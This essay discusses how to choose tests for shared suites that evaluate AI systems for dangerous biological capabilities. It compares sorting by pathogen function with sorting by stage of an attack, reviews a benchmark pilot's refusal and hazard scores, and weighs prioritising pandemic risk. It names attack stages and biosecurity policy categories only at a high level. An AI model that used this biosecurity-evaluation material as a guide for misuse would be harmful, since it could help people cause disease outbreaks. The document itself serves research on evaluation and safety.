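# Shared evaluation suites for dangerous biological capabilities in AI: choosing what to test when resources are limited

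## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation in biology, and why must testers choose?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help a person cause serious harm. In biology, testers worry most about a large outbreak of disease, whether deliberate or accidental. AI companies run these tests on new systems before release, often with help from outside specialists, and the British government set up an institute in 2023 partly to run them. A worrying result can lead a developer to add protections, limit who may use the system, or hold it back.

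In this field, a capability of concern is something an AI system can do in biology that could enable serious harm to the public if someone misused it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early account of dangerous-capability evaluation, lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should look for, from cyber-attack to deception, and puts help with building a biological weapon under "weapons acquisition". Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) have a narrower aim in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. They want testers to find out whether a system would substantially simplify, speed up or enable work that could start a pandemic in people, or its equivalent in animals or plants, whatever the user intends.

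### Capability, safeguards and risk

Capability is what a system can do when a skilled user gets the best out of it. Testers call drawing out that performance "elicitation", and doing it half-heartedly makes a system look safer than it is. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access rules that limit the public's use of the capability. Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity.

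Safeguards can keep a test from measuring what a model is capable of. The Irish Times reports in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic's leading model, Fable, hands most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Typing biology questions into Fable would therefore mostly test that arrangement and reveal little about what Fable itself can do. Testers who want to measure capability try to get a version without the filters. Other tests measure the safeguards themselves. *BioTIER* (2026), for example, is a set of prompts for checking what a model refuses. Both kinds of measurement are useful, but a low score from a system that declined half the questions is hard to interpret as a measure of either capability or safeguards.

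The risk of a biological attack depends on many factors that no test of an AI system can measure. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biology and biomedicine, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest bioweapon attack in the country's modern history. Few people with the skill to carry out such an attack want to, and people who want to rarely have the necessary skill, equipment and time.

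Evaluations test capability rather than risk mostly because a developer can measure capability before release, whereas nobody can count the people who might misuse a system next year. Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that the model itself uses them to cause harm. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, and it does not estimate how much more likely harm has become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, identifies the step from capability to risk as the main gap in the evidence and says it is unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

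A system that fails a difficult task may lack the ability, or the testers may have missed a prompt or software tool that would have let it succeed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that evaluations cannot prove that a model entirely lacks hazardous capabilities. When developers report that a system "passed", this means only that the testers did not find such capabilities.

### Language models, biological AI models and agents

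A harmless search illustrates the kind of system that testers deal with. The reporter who wrote the Transformer article, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, searched AlphaFold's online database for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein half-remembered from an old textbook. The page showed lines such as "Average pLDDT: 88.19 (High)", and the reporter lost focus.

Biological AI models are trained on biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, rather than mainly on text. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Before 2020, determining the shape of a single protein took months or years of laboratory work.

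A language model, such as Claude or GPT, is a general-purpose system that works mainly in text. The reporter could have asked one to explain the baffling line, which is a confidence score for the prediction.

An agent is a language model that uses tools and carries out a task over many steps. Given the same request, an agent might pick the right biological AI model, prepare the input, run the model and explain the answer in plain English. Agents cannot yet do this reliably across biology. However, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, cites tests in which agents already completed the first steps of choosing and operating such tools.

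These systems raise different worries. Sandbrink argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that language models mainly increase the number of people who can use existing knowledge, while biological AI models (he calls them biological design tools) raise the limit of what the most skilled people could make. An agent that operates biological AI models could do both. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the combination may have capabilities that testers would miss if they tested each part alone.

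### The main kinds of test

A question set gives every system the same written problems and scores the answers. An automated task has an agent do work on a computer, and a program checks the result. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the system. A trial with people compares a group that has the AI system with a group that has only existing resources, usually the internet.

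The difference between those two groups is uplift, or how much better people do with the AI system than without it. Uplift is closer to what governments want to know than a quiz score, because a system that answers hard questions perfectly adds little if the same person could have done as well with a search engine. Only the trials measure uplift directly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-team reports rarely record what the same people could have done with an ordinary web search.

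An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests, with rules for running and scoring them, that testers use to judge a system's capabilities. It can include any of these methods, but testers can't use all of them for every capability and every new system because nearly everything that testing needs is in short supply.

### Why testing capacity is short

The largest public laboratory trial to date gives an idea of the resources an evaluation can require. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five laboratory tasks. These were proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills as dangerous ones. About half the participants had language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Participants attended an average of 37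 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours in a fully equipped laboratory. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the main comparison was largely inconclusive.

Time is as much of a problem as cost. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, six weeks in, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began.

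Leading AI models are replaced faster than a trial like Hong's can be run and published. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, released sixteen days apart in the spring of 2025, each set a new record on the general capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That gap was short but not extraordinary. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports Epoch's figures, which show that the lead on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change four or five times between a trial's first session and the published paper, and developers also release many models that never take the lead. The trial's result therefore cannot show that a newly released model is safe, but it is still evidence of how far good scores on written tests carry over to work at the bench.

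More money would not solve all of these problems. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that builds and runs biological evaluations, said in the Irish Times article that a jump in cyber capability is easy to detect, whereas biology would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments" (experiments with real cells and chemicals). Steph Guerra of RAND, an American think tank, described a harder limit in the same article, saying that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Every ethical test in this field therefore covers only part of that process, or a substitute for it, and someone has to judge how much we can infer from it.

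These evaluations usually need specialists, who are scarce. It takes people who know the relevant biology well to write questions that a search engine cannot answer, play a plausible attacker and judge whether a plan would work, and most of them have other jobs. The shortage is worst for trials in which the experts are themselves the participants. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) counts expert uplift trials among the most risk-relevant evidence available and finds that only one developer, Anthropic, currently runs them, using a method that outsiders cannot replicate.

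Secrecy wastes some of the limited work that goes into testing, because teams that cannot see one another's tests have probably built some of the same ones several times. Developers often have a decent reason for secrecy. A detailed test of dangerous knowledge contains dangerous knowledge, so publishing it creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. When Pannu and colleagues reviewed the public statements of 12 developers in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed approach to biological testing, and half of the 12 had published nothing on their approach. Developers have since become more open. Meta gave no details then, but its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) names the question sets it used. According to the International AI Safety Report, however, developers still report results in uneven detail or withhold them.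 Outside evaluators could share the work, but they often get restricted access to the model, limited information about it and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

Tests also become less useful over time. A test is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer separates them, and this can happen soon. Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds lists a 2025 model that had already saturated a set of long-form questions about biological risk, in all five stages the set covers. A test can also fail, less noticeably, when developers train the next model on data that includes its questions or close copies of them. The score then rises without a matching rise in ability. In either case, the same few specialists have to write new questions.

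### What to test, and how thoroughly

Pannu and colleagues sort the capabilities of concern into seven categories. With three kinds of system and four kinds of test, that makes 84 combinations to consider for each new release. Many of them don't make sense (nobody can put an English question to a model that reads only protein sequences), but if a third did, each round would still require 28 separate pieces of work, some on the scale of Hong's trial. Pannu and colleagues call it "infeasibly large" to test for every way in which a model might contribute to a biological accident or misdeed, however minor. They add that trying would itself do harm, because the resulting restrictions would hold back science and preparation for natural outbreaks too much.

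Testers therefore choose what to test, whether or not they say so. Quick automated tests let them check many capabilities on every new model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of automated tasks for agents, treats fast, repeatable scoring as a design requirement because new models arrive so quickly. But good scores on a computer may not carry over to the laboratory. A long trial is closer to laboratory work, but it uses up the year's budget on one or two capabilities. Meta used public question sets and some of its own, covering biological knowledge and experimental design, and acknowledges in its report that this selection does not cover every capability that could matter in real use.

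When each developer decides alone what to test, the public gets results that are hard to compare, with some capabilities tested many times and others perhaps not at all. A suite shared by several developers and governments could spread the cost of the expensive tests and make results easier to compare. Omissions would matter more, though, because another company's tests may catch a capability that one company leaves out, but quite possibly nobody would test for one missing from the shared suite. The suite's designers have to decide which capabilities to include and how thoroughly to test each, using tests that rival companies and more than one government can run.

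## Which biological capabilities could a suite test?

"Help with biological weapons" is too broad to test as a whole, so test writers break it into pieces small enough for an expert to write a question about. They have done this in two main ways. Some sort capabilities by biological function, meaning what a system could help someone do to a pathogen or toxin, such as making it spread more easily. Others sort them by stage of the threat pathway, the series of steps that would all have to succeed for an attack to cause harm.

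Whether a suite is sorted by function or by stage makes a big difference to which AI models it focuses on. A biological AI model that redesigns proteins would get a lot of attention in a suite sorted by function and hardly any in one sorted by stage. The opposite is true of a chatbot that is good at planning purchases so that no supplier becomes suspicious.

### Sorting by biological function

Biologists debated dangerous experiments long before people worried about chatbots. They call research "dual-use" when it has a good purpose but someone could misuse the results. For example, a laboratory might study how a virus moves between species to help predict outbreaks, but someone could conceivably use its findings to cause one.

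In the United States, much of this argument took place at the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review. A 2006 panel, co-chaired by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, shifted the focus from dangerous organisms to the properties that make them dangerous. A 2018 report sorted the field into classes of capability, from re-creating known viruses to modifying the human immune system, and identified technical barriers to each. In a 2024 paper, Pannu and colleagues matched those barriers with AI developments that might lower them. One barrier was that scientists understood too little about the microbes that live in the human body, and biological AI models might supply some of that understanding.

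In 2024, Pannu's team used the seven categories of concern from an older American policy on dual-use research. The White House science office updated that policy in May 2024 and rearranged the list. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues adopted the new arrangement in their 2025 paper, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They identified how an AI system might help produce each experimental outcome that the policy singles out.

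The policy has two categories. Category 1 contains nine outcomes that make an experiment worth a risk assessment:

- a pathogen spreads more easily
- a pathogen does more harm to those it infects
- a toxin becomes more poisonous, or a new toxin appears
- a pathogen or toxin lasts longer in the environment or disperses better
- a pathogen or toxin affects different hosts or tissues
- standard tests become worse at detecting it
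- treatments or preventive drugs work less well against it
- existing immunity protects less well against it
- a population becomes more susceptible to it

Category 2 covers pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Three of its four entries repeat items from Category 1 (spread, harm and escape from immunity) but apply only to people. The fourth covers making, using or transferring an eradicated pathogen or one with pandemic potential. The table therefore has 13 entries but only about ten distinct ideas. These are close to the old seven categories, because the update split three of those in two and moved another, on bringing back eradicated pathogens, into Category 2.

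For most entries, Pannu and colleagues describe an AI system that can predict or design a particular biological property. For several, they also include fast methods of producing laboratory data on that property, since developers could use the data to train a better model. The list is meant as an illustration, and much of it was still prospective when they wrote it. They considered only the design of viral variants that evade immunity to be fully realized and scientifically validated.

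*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a review of the same class of models, helps explain why lists of dangerous experiments carry over to AI. Finding out which hosts a virus can infect used to require animal experiments, but biological AI models can increasingly predict this. The useful and harmful versions of a skill are also hard to separate. For example, a model that designs proteins to stick to a virus as a treatment could be misused to help a virus stick to human cells.

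Categories borrowed from a government policy can become outdated when the policy is revised. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Designers of a shared suite should therefore check their categories against the text in force when they start. The names of the categories will probably change more than the biology they cover, given how much of the old list survived the last revision.

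*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that design mutations, distills its eight risk categories from the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance, the EU AI Act and two American executive orders. The orders are Order 14292 and the 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration had already revoked. A category that appears in most of these sources would probably survive if one of them were withdrawn. Governments sharing a suite would also find such a category easier to accept than one taken from a single country's rules.

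### Why not test knowledge of listed pathogens?

Governments have long controlled dangerous pathogens by naming them on lists. A tester could write twenty questions about each listed organism. The test would be quick to build and easy to explain to a minister.

Pannu and colleagues advise against choosing tests from a list of organisms. They argue that biotechnology has become modular, with researchers moving parts of one organism into another to give it new traits, so a list of whole organisms is a poor guide to what one part will do in another organism. A list also cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet, which is a serious gap when the systems under test are built to design new things. They also worry that people who have dealt with everything on a list may feel falsely secure and stop looking for what is missing from it. They cite the Lemon-Relman panel's view that it is futile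 to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology.

Quizzing AI models on listed pathogens can also give misleading results. A language model might recite facts about every listed pathogen without being able to do anything useful with them, so the quiz would overstate its capabilities. It would miss the capabilities of a model trained only on protein sequences, which can't recite anything but might be able to design a protein with a worrying property.

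Lists are still the best tool for some jobs because they set clear boundaries, which makes rules easy to follow. Pannu and colleagues think they remain useful for export controls, law enforcement and other ways of limiting access to whole organisms. For example, a customs officer inspecting a vial needs to know whether its contents are on the list, and a description of "enhanced transmissibility" wouldn't help them determine that.

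Capability categories are vaguer, which is a problem for a shared suite. Two developers could both claim to test whether a system can help a pathogen spread, even if one set an undergraduate exercise and the other a research problem. Pannu's team admit that their categories are generic and that someone still has to turn them into standardized tests. They want the tests to be "pathogen-agnostic", or independent of any particular organism. But a practical task has to involve some organism, presumably a harmless one, and testers then have to show that skill with it carries over to the dangerous ones.

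### Sorting by stage of an attack

Some developers, including OpenAI, start from what an attacker would have to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of tests that cover five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Magnification and formulation roughly mean growing the material and preparing it for release.

The most detailed public attempt of this kind is the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, described in three papers in December 2025. (A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems, but these papers also use the word for a single test item.) In the first paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) make three criticisms of earlier tests. They write that the questions were disorganised and didn't connect the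 steps of an attack. In their view, the tests also ignored how much help different attackers need, although an answer that greatly helps an amateur may be useless to a state weapons programme. Finally, they say the tests left out work that isn't biology, such as recruiting people or avoiding the police.

In their example of the jumble problem, two models answer 100 questions in ten groups, each measuring a different aspect of risk. One model gets four questions right in every group, for a total of 40. The other gets every question right in five groups and none in the remaining five, for a total of 50. Judged by total score, the second model looks somewhat more dangerous, but it may be the safer of the two if it failed all the questions about potential damage.

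To avoid this, the framework arranges everything in a hierarchy. The top level has nine categories of activity, from deciding to use a biological weapon to keeping the plot secret. The categories divide into 27 elements, and each element contains tasks, which are specific things an attacker would have to do or would benefit from doing. Each task has queries, which are questions an attacker might need to answer to complete it. Prompts, the exact wording testers give a model, sit below the queries. Testers can trace any answer back up to its task, element and category, and add up the results at any level.

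Ten biosecurity experts, whose backgrounds included the FBI and the White House science office, helped draw up the categories and elements. The framework's creators had expected a chain of steps, but they dropped the word "chain" because the experts described loops and alternative routes. The experts then proposed tasks they expected to stay relevant for at least five years. They marked each task as essential or helpful, and as technical, operational or both, and guessed how much a language model might help with it. They noted that some tasks apply only to certain pathogens, which suggests that a suite cannot be fully pathogen-agnostic. After the team merged duplicates, 117 tasks remained.

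Seven experts and eight people with little or no background in biology wrote the queries. The non-experts, mostly graduate students, were included to ask what an amateur would ask. Every task went to at least three writers, and tasks where AI seemed likely to help most went to five. The writers produced 2,991 queries. Researchers then reduced these to 1,361 by removing queries that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merging those with the same meaning, and setting aside those that applied to terrorism in general.

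The team has not published the full task list, because an ordered list of everything an attacker must do is itself an information hazard. It also withheld the details of the last four categories. Vetted safety researchers can request more detail. Outsiders can see how the framework is organized but can't easily check whether the experts missed anything.

The framework currently covers only bacteria. Its creators call it a proof of concept and intend to extend it to viruses and other organisms. They also left out biological AI models and automated laboratories, and say agents need more attention in future work.

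### From queries to a finished test

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned this structure into test items. The team gathered more than 7,000 candidates from people who wrote prompts through a website, red-team exercises, and existing question sets. In the opening paper, the team had planned to use participants with different levels of skill for the red-team exercises.

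Only 1,010 of these items, about one in seven, remained after the team removed duplicates, checked whether each remaining item could reveal uplift, and did a final check for general quality. The uplift check removed prompts that a person could easily answer with ordinary search tools. Counting existing questions could therefore mislead anyone planning a shared suite, because many of those questions probably duplicate one another or test only what a search engine could supply.

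An item could pass the uplift check for four reasons. The information might not be on the web, the question might be too complex for a simple search, the answer might take hours to piece together, or an ordinary search might give a wrong answer. Saving someone a few hours helps them less than telling them something they could not have found, so evaluators should probably report the two separately.

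### What the pilot found

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tested the benchmark items on one unnamed language model with its safeguards on. The model refused only 8.1% of them, which worried the team. Experts then rated the answers it gave.

On a scale of 0 to 10, the answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness (whether they contained enough detail to act on) and 3.4 for how hazardous they would be if anyone could read them. With a cut-off of 6, 88% of the answers were accurate enough to cause concern, but only 10% met the cut-off on all three measures. With a cut-off of 8, only 1% did. The team concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk. Its answers were usually accurate but left out much of what an attacker would need.

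That finding applies to one model with its safeguards on, since the team had no access to a version without them. The safeguards blocked few questions outright, but they may have made some answers vaguer. The team also didn't measure uplift directly by comparing people who had the model with people who didn't. They inferred it because the items were hard to answer with a search engine.

Every item belongs to a category, so the pilot could show which part of an attack the model helped with most. For each category, the table gives the number of tasks and queries, and the share of the pilot's answers whose combined score across all ratings reached the lower of two danger levels.

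| Category | Tasks | Queries | Answers at or above the lower danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use a biological weapon | 15 | 181 | 8.7% |
| Choosing a target | 7 | 91 | 19.4% |
| Choosing a pathogen | 8 | 133 | 11.3% |
| Acquisition | 24 | 279 | 5.3% |
| Production | 20 | 268 | 9.1% |
| Weaponization | 10 | 113 | 12.6% |
| Delivery and execution | 15 | 171 | 15.5% |
| Attack enhancement | 5 | 30 | 5.6% |
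| Operational security | 13 | 95 | 3.4% |

Ackerman and colleagues saw no drastic differences between the categories and suggested that the developer strengthen its safeguards across the board. That is reasonable for the small categories, since the figure for attack enhancement is what one answer out of 18 would give. But the figure for delivery was almost three times the figure for acquisition, and both categories appear to contain well over a hundred answers. Some of that gap may be luck, because a comparison of nine categories will turn up a few differences by chance. It still seems too large to dismiss, and it is the kind of difference that sorting by stage is meant to reveal.

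Some of the pilot's figures need careful reading. The category percentages imply more than 1,200 rated answers from only 1,010 items, so the team probably counted an item once for each category it belonged to. The 124 answers highlighted as "most dangerous" would then include repeats. The share of answers that were either hazardous or both accurate and complete is 47.6% overall but at least 76% in every category, which is impossible if both figures measure the same thing. The category figures seem to include answers that were accurate but incomplete as well. Such errors are easy to make in a first pilot, and they are a good reason for the members of a shared suite to check one another's scoring.

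### What each division misses

One of Ackerman's 27 elements is about modifying the bacterium, and it is marked as optional. Nearly everything in Pannu's table would have to fit inside that element. A suite built on the stages alone could therefore cover purchasing, recruitment and secrecy thoroughly, but include only a handful of questions on the kind of design work that biological AI models are getting better at.

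Pannu's table has the reverse problem. It has no entry for decisions that come before anyone has obtained a pathogen, which about 30% of Ackerman's queries concern, and it barely covers growing a pathogen in quantity. An attacker who used a natural bacterium unchanged would need few of the capabilities listed, so a language model could help that person a great deal and still look harmless on a test of function. This matters because the least skilled people, whom language models might help most, seem the least likely to attempt anything as ambitious as redesigning a pathogen.

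A threat pathway begins with someone who intends harm, so it excludes accidents. Pannu's team deliberately included them. A well-meaning scientist who uses an AI system to improve some property of a virus could cause the same outbreak as an attacker if the virus leaked from the laboratory. The system's contribution would show up in a test of function, whatever the scientist intended.

Sorting by stage requires designers to imagine how an attack would go, and Pannu and colleagues argue against building tests around specific threat scenarios for that reason. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on their team or among their experts has ever planned a biological attack, and that real attackers may find routes the experts did not think of. They recommend red-teaming alongside any fixed set of questions. Sorting by function avoids guessing at the attacker's plan,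 but it leaves open whether a given capability would make an attack more likely to succeed. For example, a system might be very good at designing a property that no attacker could turn into a real organism.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which proposes its own way of classifying misuse of AI "scientists", criticises Ackerman's framework for focusing too much on individual tasks. It says the framework lacks a scale for how serious an answer becomes as the help gets more advanced, and a general model of misuse from beginning to end. The complaint about the scale has some merit, because the pilot's experts rated answers one at a time. The complaint about the general model seems harsh, given that the nine categories run from the first decision to the attack itself. However, the pilot did not combine the stages. Its report card averages scores across answers, which can't show whether an AI model could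 help one person through all the essential tasks in turn.

*ABC-Bench* recommends choosing tasks that correspond to individual steps of a pathway, so that testers can use the combined results to estimate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. Even a small suite could follow this rule if it had at least one good test for each essential step. Covering an essential step is a better reason to include a test than its already being available.

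A shared suite could use both schemes, labelling each test by function and by stage where they apply. A task on escaping immunity would get both labels, while a question about recruiting staff would get only a stage. About ten functions and nine stages make some 90 possible pairs, many of which would stay empty because they make no sense. The other empty pairs would show the designers which capabilities the suite fails to test, before a new model turns out to have one of them.

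Suite developers might not need to create every missing test. Pannu and colleagues expect that some of these capabilities will tend to improve together. If two of them did, a good test of one could serve as a rough warning for both, and the suite could be smaller. They add that nobody has yet done enough work to say which capabilities improve together. Running a shared suite on many models would produce the data to find out.

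## Should capabilities that could lead to a pandemic be tested first?

Pannu and colleagues (2025) want testers to start with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. They accept that toxins and pathogens that don't spread can hurt large groups of people, but they call this harm "self-limited". Anthrax, for example, mostly harms only the people who come into direct contact with it. A pathogen that spreads from person to person, such as influenza, can go on infecting people until hospitals can't cope and governments impose restrictions that do damage of their own. Their categories come from an American policy, and this approach puts its Category 2 first, although they think every entry deserves a test.

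The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the American government much the same advice in its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024). It recommended first testing whether an AI system could help bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or help create new pathogens that could start a pandemic. Several of the paper's authors work at the centre, so this isn't independent support.

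Limited testing capacity means that testers must set priorities, but Pannu's team need further assumptions to conclude that pandemics should come first. Spread must greatly increase the harm, by enough to outweigh the lower likelihood of such an attack. AI must also be able to help cause a pandemic, or the tests would be pointless. Finally, testers who start with pandemics must not neglect smaller dangers.

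### How much difference does spread make?

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, compares COVID-19 with rabies. Rabies kills almost everyone who falls ill with it, and COVID-19 kills well under 1%, yet COVID-19 has killed far more people because it spread around the world in months. Montague argues that if an agent doesn't spread, it is only as powerful as its delivery system. The attacker has to reach every victim, so the attacker's resources limit the harm.

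Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report from wartime records that Japanese biological attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, but one started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed more than 50 million. An agent's ability to spread therefore greatly raises the worst possible harm, though most outbreaks cause far less. A state with enough resources could also kill a great many people with an agent that doesn't spread.

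### Rare catastrophes and frequent small attacks

Most known attackers outside governments have used agents that don't spread easily, and they have killed few people. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious movement contaminated restaurant food with Salmonella in The Dalles, Oregon. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, 751 people fell ill and nobody died. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 analysis that counted 24 biological crimes since 1990 and 42 incidents of bioterrorism since 1972, some of them hoaxes or threats. Together, these killed six people, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks.

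Testing for the most frequent kinds of attack first could be a mistake, because rarer, larger attacks may cause more deaths overall. Millett and Snyder-Beattie illustrate this with an earlier estimate in which attacks with biological or chemical weapons become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. An attack that kills 1,000 people would then be about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person. But because it kills 1,000 times as many people, attacks of that size would account for roughly 30 times as many deaths over a long period.

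That calculation is weaker than it looks, because the estimate includes chemical weapons, which can't spread from person to person, and no attack in the record approaches the scale of a pandemic. The paper also switches between counting deaths and counting casualties. Its example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties was carried out by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, according to Transformer.

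Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimate that research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic has between a 0.016% and a 0.8% chance a year of causing one, through accident or misuse. They cite a range of 4 million to 80 million deaths for an outbreak of laboratory influenza. Multiplying the two low figures gives an average of 640 deaths a year, and multiplying the two high ones gives 640,000. For comparison, they give a state attack on the scale of the worst Japanese one a 1% chance a year, which works out at an average of 300 deaths a year.

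On these figures, pandemics rank higher even at the bottom of the range, but only by a thin margin. The pandemic estimate treats accidents and misuse as about equally likely, so counting misuse alone would reduce 640 to 320. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their numbers rough guesses that could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The numbers support giving pandemics priority, but not any particular share of the budget.

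Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare and small mainly because it was technically difficult, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The cult Aum Shinrikyo partly supports this, because it wanted biological weapons but lacked the ability to make them. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the cult had millions of dollars and fewer than two dozen technical members, and that its attempts to make such weapons failed.

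Al Mauroni doubts that there are many such people. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he asks why an angry loner would attempt something so difficult when he could buy a rifle. Predictions that amateurs would become dangerous are also older than chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, from 2014, lists as a "myth" the idea that hobbyist biology would supply terrorists with knowledge and equipment, and quotes a 2008 article that imagined people creating new organisms in their garages. We can't tell from the record how many people gave up on biological weapons because they were too hard to make and how many never wanted them.

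### What would testers miss?

Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from traditional biosafety, which gives more attention to accidents that do less harm but happen more often. That priority makes sense in a laboratory, because safety officers can use records of frequent accidents to see whether a new rule has reduced them. There is no similar record of AI-assisted pandemics against which to check a pandemic test. Pannu and colleagues argue that the possible harm to the public is large enough to justify the change. Such a pandemic would also be hard to stop once it had begun, so waiting for better records is unattractive.

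Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, have a more practical objection. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), they say that AI companies concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. They argue that developers who test whether a system helps with pandemic viruses learn little about whether it helps with chemical weapons, explosives or biological agents that don't spread, because each requires different technical steps to make. Developers who test only for pandemics could therefore release a system without noticing that it makes a smaller attack much easier.

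Chemical weapons and explosives need their own tests, whatever a biological suite contains. The objection applies to a biological suite mainly for agents like anthrax, where it seems right. When an agent can't spread by itself, the death toll depends heavily on delivery, which a suite that prioritizes agents that spread could easily neglect. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of bioweapon development is less well understood, and most evaluations deal with designing and producing a pathogen in a laboratory.

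Hersman and Nelson also warn that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. This gives developers a good reason to watch how people use their systems, but a weaker reason to test more capabilities, since the two attacks need different skills.

Pannu and colleagues ask testers to start with pandemics, but their argument doesn't require testers to ignore agents that don't spread. Testers could reserve expensive trials for pandemic capabilities and run a few cheap tests for the rest. Those tests might also give earlier warning, because an AI system will probably be able to help with a crude attack before it can help with a pandemic.

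### Is there enough evidence that AI could help?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the danger was real enough to justify so much attention. They examined two ways AI might help an attacker: language models could supply information and plans, and biological AI models could help design something harmful. They concluded that the available research didn't show an immediate risk from either.

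Peppin and colleagues drew their evidence on language models from four studies. In the first, students used chatbots to plan an attack, but nobody compared them with people who had only the internet. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, did make that comparison and found no statistically significant advantage for people with a language model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without saying whether it was statistically significant. For biological AI models, Peppin and colleagues pointed to AlphaFold, whose predicted structures had worked less well in drug design than structures determined by experiment. They inferred that such tools were still too unreliable to be very dangerous.

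Studies this small can miss a real effect, and the systems they tested are now old. According to CSIS, outside researchers reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in July, as a precaution, it classified its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. CSIS also describes an Anthropic trial of planning and acquisition in which one employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91%. Anthropic treated scores above 80% as a sign of substantially increased risk, although the average score was lower than 91%.

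These results make it hard to maintain that a language model is just a more convenient search engine. They don't address Peppin's other main point, that information is only an early part of what an attacker needs. A person still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. Hong and colleagues tried to measure the laboratory part in the largest laboratory trial with novices, but the trial was largely inconclusive.

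Peppin and colleagues' criticism affects how to test more than what to test first. If models can't help with the physical work, there is less reason to worry about anthrax as well as pandemics. Peppin and colleagues recommend studying the whole chain of steps, including access to materials and laboratories, and paying more attention to models built for biology. Testers could follow both recommendations and still start with pandemics.

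### Novices or experts?

Testers also have to decide whom they are worried about. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), an American policy organisation, calls the two dangers that Sandbrink described "risk from diffusion" (wider access) and "risk from amplification" (greater harm by skilled people). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about both in an essay quoted by Transformer.

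Novices far outnumber experts but need help with nearly everything, while experts need much less. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

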